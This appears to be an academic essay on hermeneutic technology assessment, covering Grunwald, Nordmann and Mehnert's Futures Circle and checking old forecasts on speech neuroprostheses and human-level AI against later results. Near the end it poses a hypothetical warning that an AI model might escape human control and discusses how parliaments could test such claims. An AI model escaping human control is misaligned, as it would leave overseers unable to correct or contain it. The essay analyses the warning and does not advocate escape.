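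Nanotechnology is Grunwald's main example. He suggests that the stimulus may have been the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture to the American Physical Society or Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1986. The favourable meaning prevailed during the 1990s. In *Understanding Nanotechnology* (2016), a chapter of his book, Grunwald recalls that people often used the prefix "nano" as a synonym for good science and expected innovations in almost every branch of industry.

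Drexler had also raised darker possibilities, and in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy returned to them in a *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". The article made the loss of human control over technology a prominent theme, and people began to fear that the tiny machines once expected to bring abundance could cause catastrophe. A third phase followed this hope and fear, which Grunwald calls normalisation and Lösch calls "defuturization". By 2016, according to Grunwald, people mostly regarded nanotechnology as a special form of materials research and as entirely normal.

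Stories about a technology's future can change the research they describe. A hopeful story may attract a little funding, then large investments, and so help bring about the predicted growth. A frightening one may provoke enough resistance to stop the research.

Grunwald argues that the first framing has a decisive influence and that later speakers can modify it only gradually. His own example fits this poorly, since nanotechnology went from being seen as a wonder to a menace to ordinary materials research within 10 to 15 years. It is also hard to say which story counts as the first framing. Feynman's lecture came 27 years before Drexler's book, but according to Sand's *On "not having a future"* (2019), Drexler's activities set off the avalanche of debate. One can identify the first framing only once it is clear which story caught on.

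Grunwald also does not explain why the fear subsided. People may have come to prefer a different story. Or laboratories may have kept producing new materials but no self-copying machines, in which case the fear subsided largely because of evidence about feasibility. The research he proposes into the "biographies" of such meanings could help to separate these explanations.

Sand, a philosopher at TU Delft who supports the hermeneutic approach, also sees a problem in where the visions that occupied TA came from, since most were the work of a small group of highly educated, well-off men from the Northern Hemisphere. Sand retells an episode from the historian Patrick McCray's book on such visionaries. In August 1977, about a thousand enthusiasts met in a Los Angeles museum to hear about colonies in space, while laid-off workers outside held signs reading "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space". The workers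 also had a wish for the future, but technology assessors did not take it up. If assessors interpret only the futures that attract attention, they learn about the people who can attract it. This weakens Grunwald's claim that technology futures reveal something about "us".

His own remedy is participation. In *What Makes New Science and Technology Meaningful to Society?* (2016), the opening chapter of his book, he insists that scientists and engineers should not create social meaning alone. But citizens usually join a debate after somebody else has started it, so the more the initial stimulus matters, the less they can achieve.

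### The assessor's four roles

Assessors also take part in the circle, and Grunwald distinguishes four roles for them. As producers, they construct futures themselves, mostly in mature fields such as energy, where they can build scenarios. As users, they work with futures from research institutes or think tanks and have to watch for hidden values and interests. As critics, they question a prevailing story and offer alternatives, which Grunwald thinks may be their most important role in new fields. As observers, they follow a debate from outside and report on its state, even if the report disappoints their clients.

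The observer's role is the hardest to maintain. A parliamentary report on fears of grey goo also introduces grey goo to people who had never heard of it. In an interview with his colleague Giovanni Frigo for *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?* (Grunwald and Frigo 2026), Grunwald acknowledges a persistent tension between observing from a distance and trying to make a difference. He answers that assessors can have influence without recommending anything, by raising a question or adding an option. He says the Bundestag office's study of a blackout had an impact before the office published any results. If so, assessors are also responsible for their choice of topics. In 2017 Grunwald wrote that the different roles carry different forms of accountability, but he left the details to later work.

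### Nordmann and van der Burg on anticipation

Grunwald took from Nordmann's 2007 critique the doubt that anyone can know the consequences of a speculative technology and an interest in the present effects of promises about such technologies. He thought hardly anyone had drawn systematic conclusions from that doubt.

Nordmann went further in 2014, arguing in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* that people can prepare for the future without knowing what it will be like. He recalls a report about physics students who had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it would bounce on a marked spot. Many let go directly above the spot, and the ball carried past it. They knew the law of inertia and could have predicted the ball's path, but they misjudged when to let go, while basketball players get it right without the physics. Firefighters likewise train for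 a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant by drawing on experience of earlier accidents. Looking too far ahead can even make people less prepared. Nordmann thinks fracking surprised policymakers because they expected the future energy supply to depend on the latest science, and fracking was an old idea.

Nordmann separates two senses of "the future". In what he calls the trivial sense, it is a later moment in the world we know. Rising sea levels, which he had already exempted from his critique in 2007, are an example. In the non-trivial sense, the future is a different world whose inhabitants have changed along with their technology. Mind-reading machines belong to such a world. Nordmann considers it incoherent to ask how they will affect privacy, because to answer we would have to know how society will have developed by then.

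People may still imagine a world with such machines as an alternative to their own, as readers of utopias do, and judge whether they would want to live in it, even if they don't believe it is possible. Nordmann recommends Grunwald's interpretation of envisioned futures as groundwork for debates about whether such worlds are desirable.

The line between the two futures is as hard to draw as it was in 2007. Nordmann puts a sea-level rise of a given number of metres on one side and catastrophic climate change on the other, although a large enough rise would contribute to the catastrophe. Engineers may also reach a new capability through many small improvements, none of which looks like the start of a different world.

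In the same issue of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, Simone van der Burg defended anticipation in *On the Hermeneutic Need for Future Anticipation*, calling anticipations "meaning-giving activities". In a passage that Grunwald quotes, van der Burg writes that they serve to keep people from choosing blindly, or from considering so few possible next steps that they ignore important groups of stakeholders. A clinic, for example, can hardly say what the fertility chip means for its patients without imagining how they will use it.

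The dispute is partly about wording, since Nordmann approves of imagining alternative worlds but objects to treating them as forecasts. But van der Burg wants people to consider what could follow from a choice they are about to make, and some outcomes deserve more attention than others because they are more likely. Grunwald adopts van der Burg's premise that futures give meaning to research, and applies it mainly to futures that other people are already promoting.

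### Meaning without plausibility

Grunwald departs from the 2011 toolbox by maintaining that a hermeneutic assessor need not assume anything about the probability or plausibility of a future, because responsibility arises from how people use that future. He admits that the difference is hard to grasp and asks whether it makes sense to discuss a future's meaning without assumptions about its plausibility.

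An assessor can describe the debate about self-copying robots, tracing how fears of them spread through newspapers and research policy, without deciding whether such robots could exist. But the assessor does have to find out who believed in them, because belief affects what people do. The toolbox defines plausibility in this sense, as credibility to a particular audience. Grunwald therefore still has to consider how plausible other people find a future, even if he doesn't judge it himself.

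Holding an author responsible is different, because one cannot praise or blame the author without asking what grounds there were for the story at the time. If two researchers promise the same therapy in the same words and obtain the same grant, but one has encouraging results from patients and the other has no evidence, their stories have the same meaning and immediate effect, yet only the second researcher has misled the funder. Likewise, a warning such as Joy's may be a service to the public if the danger is real, but may do needless harm if it is not.

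Nordmann's proposal to judge futures only by their desirability has a similar limit. It can help people decide what they want, but before they fund research they also need some idea of what it is likely to achieve. The opportunity-cost argument he made with Rip depends on such an estimate.

Grunwald's other doubt concerns the control dilemma. He argues that it loses some of its force when assessors consider the present effects of a story instead of the remote effects of a technology, but he wonders whether the difficulty has just moved elsewhere. It largely has. Drexler could not foresee in 1986 what others would make of *Engines of Creation*, and by the time a story's effects are visible, institutions may have organised budgets and careers around it. Grunwald concedes that authors cannot foresee all the effects of their interventions, and mentions virtue ethics, which judges people by their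 character and care, as one way to think about their responsibility. Focusing on present effects still helps, because assessors can observe a story's effects years before there is a product, and they can often put forward a rival story more easily than a society can replace a technology.

Grunwald answers the worry that he is abandoning the future by saying that the new mode supplements the assessment of consequences. He thinks people should continue to study the long-term effects of research wherever they know enough. In the 2026 interview he lists hermeneutic knowledge as one of five kinds that TA uses, along with knowledge of systems, prospective knowledge, normative orientation and knowledge of possible measures.

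This division of labour is sensible, but it helps least in the fields for which Grunwald devised the approach. He introduced the third mode for cases in which nobody knows enough to assess consequences, so the hermeneutic reading has little to supplement there. It can add more to a study of energy scenarios, where an assessor can ask both which futures are credible and why their authors favour them.

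## Working methods and the test of hindsight, 2016 to 2026

Grunwald had given assessors reasons to interpret technology futures but few instructions for doing it. In March 2016, researchers from technology assessment and neighbouring fields met in Karlsruhe to work on the theory and methods. In December, twenty-three of them, including Lösch, Böhle, Grunwald, Nordmann and Sand, published the discussion paper *Technikfolgenabschätzung von soziotechnischen Zukünften* (2016). An English version, *Technology Assessment of Socio-Technical Futures*, followed in 2019.

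In the paper, Lösch and colleagues distinguish between studying "society in the futures", the present-day interests, fears and assumptions that people have built into a vision, and "futures in society", what the vision does once people use it. Nursing robots are one of their examples. A researcher who reads strategy papers on these robots can notice that they treat care as a technical problem and ignore the option of reorganising nursing homes. To find out whether this matters, the researcher has to look at who acts on the vision in ministries, laboratories and nursing homes. Lösch and colleagues want both kinds of study because a vision full of dubious assumptions may have no influence. They say little about how to choose methods, beyond listing techniques such as discourse analysis and field research and recommending "reflected creativity".

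ITAS had already begun to study what visions do. In *Vision Assessment*, Frey, Dobroc and colleagues (2022) explain that a realistic appraisal of a vision is essential but does not reveal its influence. The institute's researchers identified four functions from case studies: visions connect the present with a possible future, give people something to communicate about, make cooperation possible and motivate people to act. In field trials of smart grids, which use digital controls to balance the supply and demand of electricity, a shared vision gave participants with very different skills a point of reference. It helped them identify obstacles and cooperate on an experiment that nobody could plan in full. In FabLabs, open workshops with digital tools, visions strongly motivated people.

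A follow-up project, ITAS's *Socio-technical futures as socio-epistemic practices*, ran from 2020 to 2022. It used small case studies on subjects such as mobility and energy to develop an analytical matrix for other TA projects. Such studies can show how people used a vision, but it is harder to show that they would have acted differently without it.

### Assessors who promote visions

According to the discussion paper, assessors cannot be neutral observers, because they change a debate by analysing it. In *Transformatives Vision Assessment*, Frey and Schneider conclude that assessors should deliberately help create and alter visions to strengthen democracy and sustainability. Researchers can do this indirectly, by widening the range of visions or discussing them with the people concerned, which produces results that others can use. They can also do it directly, by trying to put a vision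 into practice, for instance through real-world experiments.

Frey and Schneider's main reason is that TA often takes up a vision only after powerful organisations have drawn attention to it. Many of these visions describe a technical revolution but leave the economic order unchanged. A technology may strongly affect employees and patients, yet they may lack the resources to develop and publicise a vision of their own, so researchers could help them. A concrete vision is also easier to criticise than an abstract goal. For example, people can argue more productively about a proposed public-service social media platform than about "strengthening democracy".

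This partly answers Sand's complaint that assessors interpret only the futures of people who can attract attention. But Frey and Schneider admit in a footnote that arguing for particular visions may partly close the debate the researchers just opened. In the 2026 interview with Grunwald and Frigo, Grunwald prefers the role of "honest broker", who sets out the alternatives with arguments for and against them and leaves the decision to others.

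Researchers who promote a vision also have to ask whether it could work, a question that observers may be able to set aside. A public-service platform, for example, needs money, moderators and users willing to leave their current platforms.

### The Futures Circle

In 2023 Routledge published *Hermeneutics, History, and Technology*, a collection of papers, interviews and debates edited by Grunwald, Nordmann and Sand. The publisher describes hermeneutic assessment as a way of understanding ourselves through how we imagine the future, but adds that it lets people judge the promises of technological projects. Sand's chapter on the questions of hermeneutic technology assessment is subtitled "Towards a Toolbox".

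In 2013, Grunwald proposed a list of questions about what knowledge and values a vision contains, which of its premises are hidden, where it comes from, how people use it in public debate and how it differs from its rivals. Mehnert (2024), in *The Futures Circle*, finds such questions overwhelming to answer all at once. He therefore sorts the work into three steps, taken from the philosopher Paul Ricoeur's theory of narrative. One of his examples, the idea of copying a human mind to a computer, illustrates all three.

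**Prefiguration** concerns what the people who created a vision already shared with their culture. Mind uploading draws on the wish to escape death and on a view of humans as machines. The analyst also looks for what the vision's creators left out. Comparison can make the reading more reliable. Mehnert cites a study by Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim of nuclear power in two countries. The US government saw itself as a responsible regulator containing a dangerous technology, while the South Korean government saw nuclear power as a way to build up the nation. Because the technology was much the same, the countries' histories probably explain much of the contrast.

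**Configuration** concerns how the authors turned these materials into a text, film, diagram or prototype. A writer can state that everyone will be happy, but a film-maker has to show what their happiness looks like. Genre also matters, because science fiction needs conflict, which is one reason its technologies so often turn out badly, whereas a company looking for investors will present the same change as natural and familiar. Even the phrase "emerging technology", as Nordmann had pointed out, suggests a rising tide, so people ask when the technology will come rather than whether it will.

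**Refiguration** is what happens once the vision reaches an audience. The company Nectome announced that it would scan the structure of a living customer's brain to revive the mind later on a computer. The procedure would have killed the customer. Nectome soon withdrew the claims, but the vision persisted. Mehnert argues that such visions change the concept of mind, so that people come to mean by it whatever instruments can measure. This altered concept then forms part of the background to the next vision.

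The three steps give an analyst a sensible order of work, but the last requires much stronger evidence than the others. To show that visions of uploading changed the concept of mind, an analyst would have to compare how people used the word "mind" before and after, and rule out the influence of neuroscience. Mehnert draws his examples from many studies and does not work through one case in this detail. The framework also lacks a test for deciding between two conflicting interpretations.

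Mehnert treats plausibility as something people negotiate. They find a future believable when it fits concepts they already have, and science fiction supplies many of those concepts. This may well explain why some people take mind uploading seriously. But people can also dismiss a real development as science fiction because it is familiar from films, so an audience's reaction is a poor guide to what engineers can do.

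Mehnert also uses "if and then" as a neutral name for the simplest plot of a technology future. Nordmann had introduced the phrase to describe the mistake of treating a possibility as a certainty. An analyst who uses it only as a plot name may stop checking whether the speaker has made that mistake. Two of Nordmann's examples from 2007 are now old enough to check against events.

### Speech from brain signals by 2020

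Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces. According to the minutes, completely paralysed people could spell words on a screen at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and had since reached 40, which Nordmann converts to five letters a minute. The minutes also include the suggestion that, with "a similar rate of progress", communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020.

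The date depends almost entirely on what "similar" means. Suppose a speaker produces 150 words a minute, each of five letters. At Nordmann's eight bits per letter, that is 6,000 bits a minute. The two measurements then allow very different projections:

| Assumption about growth after 2006 | Speed in 2020 | Year it reaches natural speech |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: 9.5 more bits a minute each year | About 4 words a minute | About 2630 |
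| Exponential: twentyfold every four years | About 36,000 words a minute | About 2013 |
| Exponential: doubling about every two years | About 150 words a minute | About 2020 |

Two data points cannot show which kind of growth is under way. The workshop's date fits a doubling about every two years, but neither of the projections based on the measured progress. That pace is usually associated with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially. The fit supports Nordmann's suspicion that the minutes tacitly relied on Moore's law, although other ways of converting speech into bits would shift the figures somewhat.

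Speech implants have since become much faster. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett and colleagues, 2023) reported 62 words a minute from a woman with a paralysing disease who could no longer speak intelligibly. This was roughly two-fifths of conversational speed, three years after the projected date. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system got about a quarter of the words wrong. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card and colleagues, 2024) reported accuracy of up to 97.5 per cent with another patient, who conversed at about 32 words a minute. The workshop was too optimistic, but progress was faster than linear growth, which would have given only about 5 words a minute by 2023.

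Nordmann had objected in a footnote that no existing trend led from controlling a device by concentration to "a speech-like communication of thought". He was right that the spelling devices would not simply get faster until they matched speech. In the newer systems, the patient instead tries to speak, electrodes record activity in the brain areas that control speech movements, and software converts it into words. But the prediction in the minutes concerned only the speed of speech. Nordmann added the communication of thought, which the engineers did not need to achieve.

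His distinction remains sound. A thought has meaning, and on some theories he mentions, meaning exists between people and cannot be located in one person's brain. Decoding the words that someone is trying to say does not settle whether those theories are right. Kunz and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, came closer to private mental life by decoding sentences that participants only imagined saying, with an accuracy of up to 74 per cent. Their system could also detect numbers when participants counted silently without having been told to use inner speech. Detecting such words is still far from reading a person's beliefs or intentions.

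For privacy, however, the difference may matter less than Nordmann supposed. He listed the fear of mind-reading machines among his examples of "if and then", though he noted that the philosophers James Moor and John Weckert had stated it with many qualifications. They thought that reading thoughts might be difficult but detecting signs of anger or sexual arousal rather easy. An implant that reveals unspoken words would likewise invade its user's privacy without reading thoughts in Nordmann's sense. Ethicists could have discussed this limited problem in 2007 without accepting the most extravagant predictions.

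### Human-level AI within fifty years

Nordmann's other example is a 2006 argument by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that assuming artificial intelligence was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI therefore made "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". He concluded that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years.

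Nordmann accuses Bostrom of inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty, and compares this to creationists demanding equal treatment because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. The charge is partly unfair, because in the quoted passage Bostrom asks for a possibility to be considered and does not say it is as likely as not. But the passage contains no positive evidence that intelligent machines might arrive within 50 years. One could make the same argument for any device that nobody has shown to be impossible. Bostrom needed at least a rough estimate of the likelihood, which he could have combined with the size of the stakes, as Roache did in her defence of preparing for unlikely outcomes.

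Nordmann also made a judgement of his own when he complained that Bostrom wanted people to consider the consequences of "something that remains incredible" instead of seeking better information about current technical work.

Twenty years into Bostrom's fifty-year period, human-level AI is no longer incredible. METR, which tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On its coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested. These are mostly software tasks. Whether such models count as "human-level" depends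 on which human abilities one includes, but Bostrom had asked only that people consider the possibility.

An outcome does not by itself refute an earlier estimate that it was improbable. Someone who says a die will probably not land on six has not made a mistake if it does. Nordmann went further. He offered no estimate and treated the technology's incredibility as a reason not to examine its consequences. That judgement looks worse in hindsight, but his criticism of the inference still holds, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion.

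Nordmann's concern about the present also still largely stands. The arrival of capable AI does not show that ethicists in 2007 should have spent their time on it. Showing that would require finding safeguards, concepts or laws that are better today because of the early work, and comparing them with what the same people could have achieved on other subjects. Early thinking about AI may well pass this test.

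Nordmann's call for better information has also held up, and METR's measurements are a good example of what he wanted. They raise the same question about extrapolation as the workshop minutes. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, they will grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to about 270 a year later. If they instead grow by the same number of hours each month as they have on average since March 2025, they will reach only about 43. METR has far more than two measurements, so the evidence for exponential growth is much better than it was in 2006, but the forecast still depends on the trend continuing.

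### Interpreting a warning about AI

Hermeneutic readings of AI began well before the current systems. Mehnert recounts Richard Barbrook's history of the field's early decades, when pioneers promised artificial consciousness within about ten years. In 1961 IBM announced that it would give this goal top priority, while its computers were still used mainly in weapons systems. In Barbrook's view, the hope of conscious machines helped to justify research on smarter weapons. A politician of the time could have learned something important from this analysis, even though the promised machines were far from being built.

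Suppose the head of an AI company tells a parliament that the company's next model might escape human control. An analyst using the Futures Circle would look for the stories of rebellious machines that the warning draws on. The analyst might also notice that the speaker describes AI development as a race, which makes it hard to imagine anyone deciding not to build the model. The warning may benefit the company, by advertising the power of its product or by encouraging rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Knowing this, members of parliament can ask about options the speaker left out.

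They still do not know whether the model could escape. The speaker's motives do not establish whether a warning is true. A parliament that treats the warning mainly as corporate strategy may act too late if the danger is real. It may also impose needless restrictions if it accepts a false warning. To decide, it needs tests of the model, independent access to the results, and arguments about whether behaviour in a test predicts behaviour elsewhere. Lösch and colleagues acknowledge that clients expect TA to judge long-term promises. But they hold that imagined futures matter for their effects in the present, not as predictions, and this position does not give clients that judgement.

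In the 2026 interview, Grunwald recommends matching the method to the technology's stage of development. Assessors would begin with hermeneutic and vision assessment, use scenarios once possible products become visible, and later work with engineers on particular designs. He accepts that the more speculative the consequences are, the less an assessment can guide concrete decisions. But he rejects the control dilemma's choice between acting too early and acting too late, because in practice assessors always work somewhere in between. In nanotechnology, his example, assessors used vision assessment to explore the field when there were no data, and they can now study the environmental impact of actual products by standard methods.

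AI does not pass through these stages so neatly. Grunwald uses it as an example of ordinary consequence assessment, observing that a system built for good purposes may still have unwelcome effects. The same systems also prompt warnings about what their successors might do. If time horizons keep doubling in less than four months, a model that was speculative when a parliamentary study began may be in general use before the study ends. Assessors then have to interpret the warning while also investigating whether it is true.

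Interpretation can also improve the use of technical evidence. METR measures its time horizon in hours of skilled human work, largely on software tasks, so it shows progress in programming clearly but hardly any of the progress in nursing or teaching. A legislator who understands this will not mistake the time horizon for a measure of general intelligence, but will still need it to judge how soon a warning about AI software agents might become urgent.
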